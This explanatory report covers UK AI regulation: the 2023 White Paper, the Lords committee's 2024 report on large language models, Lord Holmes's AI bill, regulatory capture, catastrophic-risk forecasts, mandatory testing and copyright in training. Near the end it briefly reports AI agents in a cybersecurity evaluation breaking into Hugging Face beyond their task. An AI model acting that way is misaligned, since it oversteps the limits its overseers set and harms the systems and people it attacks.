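# House of Lords scrutiny of UK AI regulation: the 2024 report on large language models and Lord Holmes's bill

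## The 2023 White Paper and the two responses from the House of Lords

In March 2023 the UK government decided to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) without a new law or a new regulator. Existing regulators, such as those for medicines, communications and financial services, would apply a set of general principles to AI within their own fields. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out the plan in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper, which is the usual British form for a statement of government policy.

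The House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament, responded to that decision in two ways. On 22 November 2023, Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which would have required ministers to set up a statutory body called the AI Authority. Ten weeks later, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the report of its inquiry into large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Both the committee and Lord Holmes wanted existing regulators to keep regulating AI, but they disagreed with the government, and with each other, about how much central help and legal power those regulators needed, and how soon.

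### The White Paper

Ministers expected regulators in every sector to apply five principles:

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably and resist attack throughout their life, and the people responsible should keep reassessing the risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when and why an organisation uses an AI system, and to understand its decisions to a degree that fits the risk.
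- Fairness: AI systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage, from design to use.
- Contestability and redress: people whom an AI decision harms should, where appropriate, be able to challenge it.

The principles had no legal force. Regulators were to apply them using their existing powers, mostly by issuing guidance. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gave the example of a fictional recruitment firm whose software shortlists job applicants. The Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, might work with employment regulators to write guidance on what firms should tell applicants, how to check for bias and how a rejected applicant could object. A firm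 that ignored this guidance would face a penalty only if it had also broken an existing law, such as the Equality Act 2010. Ministers said the framework would create no new rights to redress at this stage.

The UK has some 90 regulators, which could easily interpret the same principles differently. DSIT therefore promised a set of "central functions", meaning teams of officials who would help regulators apply the principles consistently. The teams would also keep a register of AI risks across the economy, watch for new developments, and monitor whether the framework was working. They would help innovators navigate the rules, inform businesses and the public, and keep the UK's approach compatible with those of other countries. The teams would start inside government, but DSIT promised to consider later whether an independent body would be better.

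After a trial period, and "when parliamentary time allows", ministers expected to legislate to place regulators under a duty to have due regard to the principles. This duty would be fairly weak, because a regulator would have to show that it had considered each principle but could still conclude that its sector needed no action. Ministers also said they might not legislate if monitoring showed that the voluntary arrangement worked.

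The best argument for relying on existing regulators is that the risk of an AI system depends on what people use it for. DSIT pointed out that software which spots scratches on machinery is low-risk even inside critical infrastructure, and that a chatbot for a clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. The medicines regulator already understands the harm a diagnostic error can do, while a new all-purpose AI regulator would have to learn this and would probably get in the way of bodies that already knew it. Existing equality, data protection, consumer and product safety law also covered many uses of AI.

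The other main consideration was the speed of change. A regulator can revise guidance far more quickly than Parliament can amend an Act. Arnav Joshi, a lawyer at the firm Clifford Chance, told the committee that the European Union had begun work on its AI legislation in 2019 and that the law would not take effect until around 2025. ChatGPT was released during that process. A government that waited could write rules for the technology that had appeared. DSIT's plan also left room for targeted laws where a gap became obvious. This had happened with self-driving cars, because the old rules depend on there being a human driver to license.

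Business groups broadly welcomed the framework for its flexibility. Their approval shows that companies found it acceptable, but is weaker evidence that it would protect the public from them. DSIT also reported complaints that unco-ordinated regulators were a burden, especially on small firms. Some businesses and regulators wanted ministers to go beyond voluntary principles, and some regulators doubted that they had the legal basis to apply the principles at all. Critics who wrote to the committee included the National Union of Journalists and two research institutes, which thought the plan expected too much of regulators or put off decisions about regulation.

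LLMs were the hardest case for a sector-based system because the same model can draft a legal letter, answer a medical question and write computer code. DSIT conceded that such models were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit, but judged that specific action on them would be "premature" because it might stifle innovation and adoption. It suggested one possible measure, a legal duty to report models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Otherwise it left the central functions to monitor LLMs. The plan therefore relied heavily on teams that did not yet exist, which were supposed to co-ordinate regulators in the meantime and supply the evidence on which ministers would decide whether to legislate.

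### What a select committee and a private member's bill can do

A Lords select committee is a group of members whom the House appoints to work on its behalf. According to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*, Lords committees study subjects, while most committees in the elected House of Commons shadow a government department. The Communications and Digital Committee covers the media, digital and creative industries. It had thirteen members when it wrote its report, including its chair, Baroness Stowell of Beeston.

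Such a committee chooses a topic, invites written evidence, questions witnesses in public, and agrees a report in private. The government has undertaken to reply within two months where possible, and the House may debate the report. Ministers must answer the committee's recommendations but need not accept them. The committee can put evidence on the public record and oblige a department to explain in writing why it disagrees, but it cannot change the law or give orders to a regulator.

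A private member's bill is introduced by a member of either House who is not a minister. Such bills can become law, but few do. In the Lords, a ballot at the start of each parliamentary session selects 25 bills, according to the Institute for Government, and peers may add others afterwards. Peers usually debate these bills on Fridays. The Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, notes that opponents in the Lords do not generally block such bills by speaking until the time runs out.

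The obstacle is the House of Commons, where a backbench MP must adopt the bill and find time for it before it can pass. According to the Hansard Society (2024), the Commons sets aside thirteen Fridays a session for private members' bills, about 65 hours in all, and bills from its own ballot take priority on the first seven. Government support therefore matters a great deal, and ministers even draft some of these bills themselves and hand them to backbenchers. PoliticsHome, a political news site, counted 192 private members' bills before Parliament in the 2019–21 session, of which seven became law. A bill that has not passed when the session ends lapses, and its sponsor has to start again.

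Lord Holmes's bill followed this pattern closely. The dates in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* show that it passed easily through the Lords. Peers held the main debate, the second reading, on 22 March 2024. They skipped the committee stage, where members go through a bill line by line, on 24 April and reached the third reading on 10 May. The bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for a general election at the end of that month, before MPs had debated it. Lord Holmes introduced a new version on 4 March 2025. The record of that day in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) contains little more than a declaration of his interests and an order to print, since a first reading is a formality. Westminster Brief lists no later stage for this version.

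Private members' bills are difficult to pass, but members often use them to draw attention to a problem. In *Private Members' Bill on Artificial Intelligence Introduced in House of Lords* (2023), the law firm Haynes Boone hoped that this one would at least push ministers to carry out their White Paper faster. Ministers had promised formal guidance to regulators by about the end of September 2023 and had not produced it when the bill appeared.

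### The committee's inquiry and its conclusions

The committee opened its inquiry on 7 July 2023 and published its report on 2 February 2024. It heard 41 expert witnesses and reviewed over 900 pages of written evidence, with Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, as specialist adviser. Its members also met small businesses and visited Google and University College London. The witnesses included AI developers such as Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind, as well as publishers, academics, regulators and the responsible minister, Viscount Camrose. Many had money at stake, and the committee said that participants' interests partly shaped the debate over how developers should release their models.

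The inquiry looked three years ahead, so its forecasts run only to the beginning of 2027. It treated LLMs as a "comparatively contained case study" of generative AI, the wider class of systems that produce text, images or other media. General legislation on AI was outside its scope.

An LLM learns statistical relationships in very large amounts of text and uses them to predict what comes next. Developers first gather the text, often with programs that copy it from websites. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its answers, to improve its predictions. Developers may then fine-tune the model on a smaller set of examples for particular tasks. The committee observed that a model can produce fluent answers that are wrong or invented, because the method is designed to produce plausible text. Engineers call these answers hallucinations. It is also often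 impossible to trace how an input led to an answer.

Developers release these models with different degrees of openness. Customers use a closed model through the developer's own service and never see its parameters, whereas anyone can download an open model's parameters, run the model on their own computers and modify it. A chart in the report puts Google's PaLM, an internal research model at the time, at the closed end of the range and the freely available BLOOM at the open end. OpenAI's GPT-3, which customers reached over the internet, is in between. The committee preferred the phrase "open access" because people disagree about what counts as open source.

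The committee endorsed the White Paper's overall approach, including its reliance on existing regulators, but found that the government was setting up the central functions too slowly. In November 2023, eight months after ministers had promised these functions, regulators who gave evidence still did not know what form they would take. The committee also wanted ministers to shift some of their attention from high-stakes AI safety back to commercial opportunity and near-term harms, to settle the copyright dispute, and to give the main regulators standard powers to obtain information and carry out audits.

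Witnesses disagreed about whether LLMs needed their own Act. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, advised starting early so that developers did not get a "free pass", and cited medicine and aviation as proof that governments can regulate fast-moving technical fields. The Glenlead Centre warned that without legislation the UK would become a "rule-taker", with its companies complying with stricter rules written elsewhere. But the software firm Mind Foundry feared that badly designed rules would make the country miss opportunities. Rachel Coldicutt of the consultancy Careful Industries warned that hasty rules can be poor ones that discourage useful work, while late rules have to undo established business models.

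The committee gave its own examples of regulating too early and too late. An Act of 1865 required a person to walk in front of motorcars waving a red flag, which soon looked absurd. Seatbelts, invented in 1885, became compulsory for drivers only in 1983. The committee judged that a large statute devoted to LLMs alone would be premature, because the technology was so new and uncertain that Parliament might unintentionally hold back useful innovation.

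The committee was rejecting only a single large statute about one technology, and only for the time being. The same report recommended mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models, with powers to suspend a release or order a product off the market, and the government could hardly exercise such powers without some legal basis. Viscount Camrose held a similar view, telling the committee that he had no "philosophical objection" to legislation and expected binding requirements eventually. The committee took no position on a bill like Lord Holmes's because general AI law lay outside its remit.

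### Lord Holmes's case for legislating now

Lord Holmes wanted Parliament to act without waiting for the trial period to end. His bill would have put a central body on a statutory footing to make sure that existing regulators took account of AI, to align their approaches and to look for gaps between them. In *AI Regulation Report* (2025), published shortly before he brought the bill back, he based his argument on eight people already affected by AI, including a voter, a benefit claimant, a job seeker and a transplant patient, and concluded that "it's time to legislate". He started from the people subject to automated decisions, whereas the White Paper started from the needs of innovators and regulators. Lord Leong, speaking for Labour, then in opposition, showed some sympathy with his position. He saw consensus in the earlier debate that some kind of AI regulation was needed, as the 2024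 record from Parallel Parliament shows.

Lord Holmes's plan borrowed heavily from the government plan he was criticising. According to Haynes Boone's summary, the AI Authority would have monitored the framework, assessed risks across the economy, scanned for new trends, supported trials of new products and worked for compatibility with foreign rules. DSIT had assigned nearly the same tasks to its central functions, and had raised the possibility of an independent body to run them. But ministers could set up, shrink or reassign a team of officials as they pleased. A statutory authority would have duties set by Parliament, and a later government would need legislation to abolish it.

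## Regulatory capture and the focus on catastrophic risk

Any body that co-ordinates AI regulation, whether a team of officials or a statutory authority, needs people who understand the technology, and in 2023 many of those people worked for the companies the rules would cover. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee worried that relying on them would let a few firms shape policy to suit themselves. It also thought ministers had become preoccupied with the most extreme dangers of AI. Some critics connected the two problems, because warnings about extreme dangers often came from the developers of the most advanced models.

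### How companies might capture AI policy

Regulatory capture happens when rules come to serve the firms they govern, or some of those firms, rather than the public. Companies can cause it by lobbying, but it can also happen without anyone intending it. Officials who lack technical knowledge may rely on a small circle of private experts. A department can also fall into groupthink, where one view dominates because nobody has the job of challenging it. The result may be rules that only established companies can afford to follow.

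The committee saw signs that private influence was growing. Witnesses said the public sector had little AI expertise and needed closer links with industry, including exchanges of staff. Technology companies were reportedly paying the salaries of people working on AI policy in the US Congress. Developers had formed rival associations. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic led the Frontier Model Forum, while Meta and IBM backed the AI Alliance, which promoted "open science".

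Neil Lawrence, professor of machine learning at Cambridge, warned of "a very serious danger of regulatory capture". Andreessen Horowitz, an American venture capital firm, said that large AI businesses must not become a "government-protected cartel" on the basis of "speculative claims of AI risk". The committee also cited the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly campaign group, which feared that dominant firms would distract policymakers with "far-off, improbable risks".

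They argue that a company with a closed model can gain an advantage by warning ministers that advanced AI could cause a disaster, even if it sincerely believes the warning. In their account, ministers respond with licences or compulsory tests, and the cost falls hardest on small companies and on developers of open models, who cannot control how people use a model once they have downloaded it.

Regulatory capture is plausible, but the evidence that it had happened in the UK was thin. The committee relied mostly on testimony and press reports, and gave no example of a company influencing a British rule in its favour, though there were hardly any AI rules to influence. The critics also had commercial interests. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, including developers of open models, and strict rules on releasing models could cost it money. A commercial motive is a good reason to check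 a claim, but the claim may still be true. Google DeepMind told the committee that nobody can reverse the spread of a model once it is openly available, which is correct even though Google sells access to closed models.

The committee looked closely at only one possible conflict of interest. Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, chaired the government taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute, and he and his investment platform had put substantial money into companies in the same field. DSIT said he had agreed to several safeguards, including selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models (large general-purpose models, including LLMs) or safety tools for them. The committee questioned Hogarth in public and DSIT's most senior official in private, and was reassured by the seriousness of the process. It found "no suggestion of a link" between his investments, his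 appointment and the later changes in policy. But it criticised DSIT for publishing too little about the safeguards and setting no deadline for confirming that they were complete.

For senior AI posts, the committee therefore wanted a public statement within six months of appointment to confirm that the safeguards were in place. It suggested several wider measures for DSIT and the regulators:

- measuring how new policies and standards affect competition
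- "red teaming", in which critics deliberately attack a draft policy before ministers adopt it
- more technical training for officials
- publishing proposed technical standards for consultation

The committee also asked ministers to make market competition an explicit aim of AI policy. Most of these steps are fairly cheap and would improve policy even if the fear of capture were exaggerated. The thin evidence therefore weakens the committee's statement that the risk was "real and growing" more than it weakens the recommendations. When the committee asked Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, what DSIT was doing about capture, he offered no new governance measures and talked about removing barriers for smaller companies.

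### The turn towards safety in 2023

On 29 March 2023, the day of the White Paper, ministers announced a taskforce to build British capability in foundation models. In April they gave it £100 million and asked it to secure "sovereign capabilities", meaning AI under the country's own control, and to encourage the use of safe models. In June the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a global summit on AI safety, and DSIT appointed Hogarth. In September ministers renamed the Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, to reflect its work on the risks of the most advanced systems. At the summit in November they announced that it would become the AI Safety Institute. Its original work on British capability and public-sector adoption remained in DSIT.

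DSIT also closed two advisory bodies with broader interests that year. On 7 July, the day the committee opened its inquiry, the department disbanded the AI Council, which had advised on the growth and adoption of AI since 2019. It closed the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in September.

Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, told the committee that safety was important but that the government had gone into "the tunnel of safety and security risks". She thought earlier work on skills, adoption and help for disrupted industries was slipping. The Open Data Institute said the summit's agenda reflected a narrow view of risk that large technology companies had mostly shaped.

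The committee's own, more practical objection was that a country with no commercial AI industry would struggle to recruit safety researchers. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai, a company that works on open models, had pointed out that people often learn the skills needed for AI safety by working on commercial models. The Royal Academy of Engineering expected such a country to lose influence over international standards as well.

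Among the government's witnesses, Dame Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser, said the work remained balanced even though the public rhetoric had changed. Hogarth defended the emphasis on safety, saying there was "a certain urgency to the national security challenge" and that ministers should deal with it before turning to opportunities. Camrose conceded that the government's tone had swung between innovation and risk, and hoped to give them equal emphasis in future. He said DSIT had closed the advisory bodies to become more agile.

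Spending supports McLean's account better than the committee's. The AI Safety Institute was to receive about £400 million by the end of the decade, including £35.5 million for 2023–24. Ministers had promised £900 million in March 2023 for a supercomputer and shared computing facilities for AI research, and added £500 million in November. The total of £1.4 billion was three and a half times the safety budget, though less than the £2.5 billion that Microsoft alone planned to spend on British data centres over three years. Comparing the two government budgets is imperfect, because ministers announced the £900 million before they turned towards safety and because safety researchers need computers too. But they added the £500 million in the same month as the summit, so safety had clearly not crowded out other spending. The committee had a stronger case in criticising where ministers directed their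 attention and whose advice they took.

### How likely the committee thought a catastrophe was

People use words such as "catastrophic" loosely in debates about AI. The committee borrowed a scale from the government's National Risk Register to make its judgements easier to compare.

| Level | Economic damage | Deaths | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Tens of billions of pounds | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 |
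| Significant | Billions of pounds | 201 to 1,000 | 400 to 2,000 |
| Moderate | Hundreds of millions of pounds | 41 to 200 | 81 to 400 |
| Limited | Tens of millions of pounds | 9 to 40 | 18 to 80 |
| Minor | Millions of pounds | 1 to 8 | 1 to 17 |

The WannaCry cyber attack of 2017 affected 30 per cent of NHS trusts and cost £92 million. It would count as limited if judged by cost alone.

The committee expected the most immediate security harms over the next three years to be minor to moderate. It thought LLMs would mainly make existing crimes easier, including hacking, terrorist propaganda, child sexual abuse images and disinformation. Lyric Jain, head of the counter-disinformation company Logically, estimated that Russia's Internet Research Agency had spent at least $10 million on its campaign around the 2016 US election. He thought a private individual could now produce comparable material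 for $1,000.

The committee judged catastrophic risks "not likely within three years, though this cannot be ruled out". It considered three scenarios: a model could help someone make and release a biological or chemical agent, new models could carry out destructive cyber attacks with little human help, or a model connected to the power or water supply could suddenly fail. Its definition of a catastrophe was slightly inconsistent. One passage refers to over 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties "and/or" damage above £10 billion, while the summary joins deaths and damage with "and". The difference matters for cyber attacks, which can cause great financial damage without killing many people.

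A more serious weakness was the lack of agreed warning signs for a catastrophe. McLean said that governments understood the warning signs for pandemics but did not have them "spelled out" for the worst AI risks. John McDermid, a safety engineer at York, compared LLMs with civil aviation, where engineers design software so that they can find faults quickly. When British air traffic control failed in 2014, they found the bug within 45 minutes, but he did not think anyone could yet analyse an LLM in that way. The committee called the lack of indicators an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the AI Safety Institute to publish some as an immediate priority. It was right to do so, because it is hard to update a forecast that disaster is unlikely without agreed signs that it is becoming more likely.

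The committee separately considered existential risk, meaning a global threat to human life. In the usual scenario, governments or companies build extremely capable AI into important systems to gain an advantage and then lose control of it. The committee thought it "almost certain" that no such disaster would happen in the next three years and "highly likely" that none would in the next ten.

Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the LLM company Cohere, saw no strong existential risk from these models. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought they were incomplete because they could not make and carry out long-term plans, but he was not certain that researchers would need more than 20 years to fix this. The committee accepted that there was a remote chance of an existential disaster and that some experts were concerned. In its summary, it nevertheless called the wider concerns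 "exaggerated", which is stronger than this mixed evidence supports.

### Why the committee wanted mandatory tests

The committee asked ministers to pay less attention to extreme risks but also recommended compulsory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models. These positions are compatible because an unlikely disaster can justify some preparation if it would be very severe and the government has no means of stopping it.

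In June 2023 Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the government early access to their models for safety research. Other pledges followed at the summit. The committee welcomed these commitments but thought it would be "naïve to believe voluntary agreements will suffice in the long-term". Company leaders can change suddenly, as the dispute over OpenAI's governance in late 2023 had shown, and new leaders may not honour their predecessors' promises. The government also had no such agreement with any Chinese company, although Chinese developers were likely to produce very capable models.

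The committee was most concerned about what would happen if a developer ignored the government's advice. Camrose suggested the developer might break some existing rule and face a penalty. But the committee found no clear power to enforce safety requirements before release, and few ways to recall a dangerous model or make a website remove it. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, has comparable powers over some products, but Parliament did not design them for software usable in almost any industry.

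The proposed powers to suspend a release or order a recall or removal would fill that gap when there was a credible threat to public safety. The committee also wanted developers to share their test results with the government, and wanted ministers to be able to insist that developers follow safety recommendations. Deciding which models to test would be difficult. Regulators could look at a model's size, its cost, the computing power used to train it or what it can do. The committee thought capability was probably the best guide but the hardest to measure, and suggested a combination of these criteria that could change with the technology.

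Large technology companies had led many of the calls for more testing, so the recommendation might create the barrier to competition that the committee feared. To reduce this danger, the committee proposed limiting the tests to the riskiest models and involving civil society in their design. It also said the tests must not impose undue barriers, particularly on providers of open models. These measures would help, but the committee did not say who should pay for the tests, and the cost would matter greatly to a small developer.

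### The government's reply

The UK Government replied in its *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'* (2024), which Parliament published on 2 May. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan (2024), had signed the covering letter on 17 April. She agreed that ministers should guard against conflicts of interest, and said everyone joining the AI Safety Institute's research unit had to declare any they had. She did not adopt the committee's proposals for red teaming or for public confirmation that safeguards were complete.

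On the balance of policy, Donelan listed £3.5 billion of investment in AI since 2014, including £1.5 billion for computing and £100 million for the institute. The institute's figure is much lower than £400 million, probably because it covers only the first two financial years. On catastrophic risk, she pointed to the institute's model testing and to a new DSIT team that was compiling a register of AI risks. She set no date for the warning indicators that the committee had wanted immediately.

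Binding rules were the issue on which Donelan moved closest to the committee's position. She accepted that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every jurisdiction" and that competition between developers made it necessary to watch whether they kept their promises. But she refused to "rush to regulate" before the government better understood the risks and possible remedies. She promised an update on developers' responsibilities by the end of the year but did not commit to powers of suspension or recall.

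Baroness Stowell (2024) replied on the day of publication. She welcomed the investments but noted that ministers had conceived many of them before the shift towards safety, which she placed between April 2023 and January 2024. She was disappointed that ministers had made no public commitment to stronger safeguards against capture, and said such safeguards had to "go beyond declaring interests".

In a further letter on 16 May, Donelan (2024) said that the government had brought expertise in-house "without compromising our impartiality" and that the institute was not a regulator. This was only a partial answer, because although employing experts reduces a department's dependence on outside advice, Donelan also said that the institute had recruited people with experience at leading AI companies, who might bring the industry's assumptions with them. The committee had asked for structured criticism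 of policy because of this risk.

Parliament dissolved two weeks later. When peers debated the committee's findings on 21 November 2024, Lord Vallance replied for the new Labour government, according to Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024).

### The forecasts and the law in December 2026

The committee's main forecast covers three years and has held so far. By early December 2026, two months before that period ends, no known AI incident had caused deaths or damage in the UK on anything like a catastrophic scale.

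Its account of what the models could do is more dated. In 2024 the committee reported that no model yet seemed able to carry out sophisticated cyber attacks semi-autonomously, though it warned that sudden leaps were possible. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the independent evaluator METR confirmed in August.

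In the break-in, the agents went beyond their task without a criminal directing them, whereas the immediate security threats on the committee's list all involved people using AI to do harm. The committee had mentioned loss of control as a possible source of risk, but mostly discussed it as a distant one. Its ten-year forecast about existential risk runs until 2034, so it is too early to judge. However, Russell thought LLMs were some way from posing such a risk because they could not carry out long plans, and that reason is much weaker now that they work as agents.

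Ministers have since adopted some of the committee's reasoning. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament on 12 October 2026 that the government could not "rely solely on the companies developing these technologies" to assess their risks. The AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) had more than 100 technical specialists, up from 30 in April 2024, and was testing new models such as Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But Narayan said ministers had spent the previous few weeks working with developers and the US government to "retain" access to models before release. They would not have needed to negotiate if the institute had a legal right to test the models.

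In September, peers called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, according to Ross Kelly's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026). The government chose to amend one of its bills already before Parliament, the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, which started in the Commons and had reached the Lords by June 2026 (UK Parliament). The bill's main purpose is to protect essential services such as health, energy and drinking water.

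The government tabled its AI amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the stated aim was to understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with the details left to secondary legislation after consultation with industry. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described much wider powers that would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models and penalise those that refused. A developer could come within the law as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith objected that the government had introduced the clause so late that a debate on 26 October was probably the only real chance to examine it.

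As Smith described it, the clause would provide much of the inspection and testing that the committee wanted, at least for models that essential services use. It was not a general system of tests before release. On 18 November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed gaps in British law that included the lack of statutory access to models, of evidence of safety before release and of a power to stop dangerous systems.

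Ministers still oppose a general testing requirement. In early December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of the most advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Reynolds argued that if Britain acted alone it could lose access to technology developed overseas. Some evidence supports this concern. Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11 per cent in the EU. But the British delays occurred before the new clause could have taken effect, so they are weak evidence of how developers would react to a testing law.

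The government also has more to lose from a delay than it did in 2024, because it now uses advanced models to defend its own systems. Narayan reported that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments.

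## Copyright and the training of language models

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee was even more worried about copyright than about regulatory capture. Witnesses told its 2024 inquiry that developers had trained LLMs on vast amounts of other people's writing, often without asking or paying the owners. Ministers would not tell the committee whether they thought this was legal.

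### How copyright law applies to training

In the UK, copyright arises automatically when someone creates an original work such as a novel, an article or a photograph. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, anyone who copies the whole work or a substantial part of it infringes copyright, unless the owner has given permission or the Act makes an exception.

Training an LLM involves copying from the start. Programs called web crawlers gather text for a dataset, and the developer then removes duplicates, cleans the text and splits it into short sequences called tokens. These steps usually create several more copies, though some last only briefly. But the finished model consists of parameters rather than a collection of texts.

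Models sometimes memorise passages. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) cites research in which specialists extracted near-verbatim copies of entire books from models. A court may therefore have to decide both whether the developer infringed copyright while building the dataset and whether the finished model is itself a copy.

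The Act contains two relevant exceptions. One allows text and data mining, which means copying and analysing large bodies of material by computer to find patterns, but only for non-commercial research, so it does not cover a company training a product for sale. The other allows temporary copies that are brief or incidental and are essential to the technological process that creates them. These copies must have no economic significance of their own, and their only purpose must be to enable a lawful use of the work.

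Lawyers disagree about whether commercial training can meet these conditions. Hayleigh Bosher, who teaches intellectual property law at Brunel University London, told the committee that the exception was narrow and did not apply to LLMs. Dan Conway, chief executive of the Publishers Association, agreed. Their reading seems more natural, because a dataset that a company uses to build a valuable product is hard to describe as having no economic significance.

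### The arguments of publishers and developers

Conway said that developers were infringing copyright "on an absolutely massive scale" when they collected, stored and processed text. He added that some models' answers were clear evidence that they had been trained on Books3, a database of pirated books.

OpenAI replied that it complied with all applicable laws and that "copyright law does not forbid training". Stability AI, which makes an image generator, relied partly on fair use, an American legal doctrine. Microsoft argued that nobody should need a licence to mine works that are publicly available and lawfully accessed. It said that copyright does not protect ideas and that people should be free to use technology to read, learn from and understand what others have published.

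The comparison with reading overlooks the fact that a developer has to copy the text before training can begin, whereas a student can read a library book without copying it. Bosher objected to the comparison because developers have a commercial purpose and people who read for interest do not. This is a weaker argument, since novelists and journalists also read partly to earn a living. In the 2026 inquiry she put more weight on the breadth of the legal right, which covers copying in any form and by any means. Andres Guadamuz of the University of Sussex told the same inquiry that building a training dataset almost always involves copying at some point, so doing it without permission could infringe copyright.

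Developers also argued that they needed copyrighted material. OpenAI said it was "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials", and others warned that models trained on less data would be less accurate or more biased. Developers may well need the material, but they could pay for it. The Financial Times said that legal ways to obtain its articles already existed and that developers had chosen not to use them. OpenAI itself had a deal with the Associated Press. But the IP Federation doubted that licensing could work for the quantities of text that large models need.

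Much of the policy dispute is about whether developers should need owners' agreement before training on their works (opt-in) or be free to train on any work unless its owner objects (opt-out). Stability AI said it already let owners opt out, and that having to obtain licences first would "stifle AI development" and drive it to more permissive countries. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also preferred opt-outs. Richard Mollet of RELX, an information company that owns a lot of copyright material, thought the European Union's mixed system worked tolerably well.

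Getty Images, a photograph library that was already suing Stability AI, called opt-outs "ask for forgiveness later" mechanisms and said that copyright law required permission in advance. Publishers' Licensing Services pointed out that a model cannot easily unlearn a work, so an objection may come too late. DMG Media, a newspaper publisher, said it was not always clear whether a crawler was gathering pages for a search engine or for AI training. A publisher that opted out by blocking the crawler might therefore lose the readers and revenue that search engines bring.

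### What the committee recommended

The committee accepted that the law was complex but thought its purpose was clear. It said copyright should reward creators, stop others from using their work without permission and encourage innovation, and that the law was failing to do this. The committee concluded that it was unfair for technology companies to make large profits from other people's work without permission or payment.

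Viscount Camrose, then minister for both AI and intellectual property, said the government was waiting for the courts to interpret the law. Rob Sherman of Meta expected this to take "a decade or more". The committee added that judges might decide cases on narrow grounds, or the parties might settle, and that meanwhile unpaid training would become normal business practice. It wanted ministers to act sooner, with five main steps:

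- The government should publish its view on whether the law protected copyright owners well enough. If the law was seriously uncertain, it should set out options for changing it.
- If talks on a voluntary code for AI and copyright had not succeeded by spring 2024, ministers should prepare to settle the dispute, with legislation if necessary.
- Developers should disclose whether their web crawlers were gathering material for AI training.
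- The government should work with licensing agencies and data owners to create large, high-quality datasets, and use its own purchasing to encourage good practice.
- Copyright owners should have a way to check whether training data contained their work.

Google DeepMind said checking training data would be technically challenging. PRS for Music, which collects royalties for songwriters, answered that developers had designed these products and should have built in proper records from the start. The committee expected the voluntary code to provide the checks, so this recommendation depended on talks that were already late.

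The committee asked only that creators be able to exercise their rights under either an opt-in or an opt-out system, and did not choose between the two. This was hard to reconcile with its view of fairness, because an opt-out system lets companies use a work without permission unless the owner objects.

### The opt-out plan and the Lords' amendments

In 2022 the Intellectual Property Office, the agency responsible for copyright, proposed to allow text and data mining for any commercial purpose. The committee criticised the plan, and ministers dropped it. The office then held talks between developers and copyright owners to write a code by summer 2023, but they failed to agree on one. Ministers conceded this in February 2024, a few days after the committee reported. The government's reply to the committee in May did not settle the legal question either.

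In December 2024 the new Labour government consulted on four options: leaving copyright law alone, requiring licences in all cases, allowing commercial text and data mining without restriction, or allowing it unless owners opted out. Ministers said that developers faced "legal uncertainty" and that the status quo could not continue. They preferred the opt-out, along with duties on developers to be more transparent.

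The consultation received more than 11,500 responses, including 10,112 through an online survey. Of the survey responses, 88 per cent supported requiring licences in all cases and only 3 per cent supported the government's preferred option. These figures do not reliably measure public opinion, because people chose whether to take part, but they showed ministers how strongly creators opposed the plan.

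Peers were considering the Data (Use and Access) Bill during the same period. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer and film director, proposed amendments to reinforce existing copyright law and make developers disclose more about the works they had used. More than 400 people and organisations from the creative industries signed a letter supporting her. A group of AI founders, investors and academics called the amendments "a serious threat" to Britain's potential to lead in AI. Sir Chris Bryant, a minister in the departments for culture and technology, sympathised with the aim but said a bill about data was the wrong place for it. Peers voted for versions of the amendments several times in 2025, and the Commons rejected them each time.

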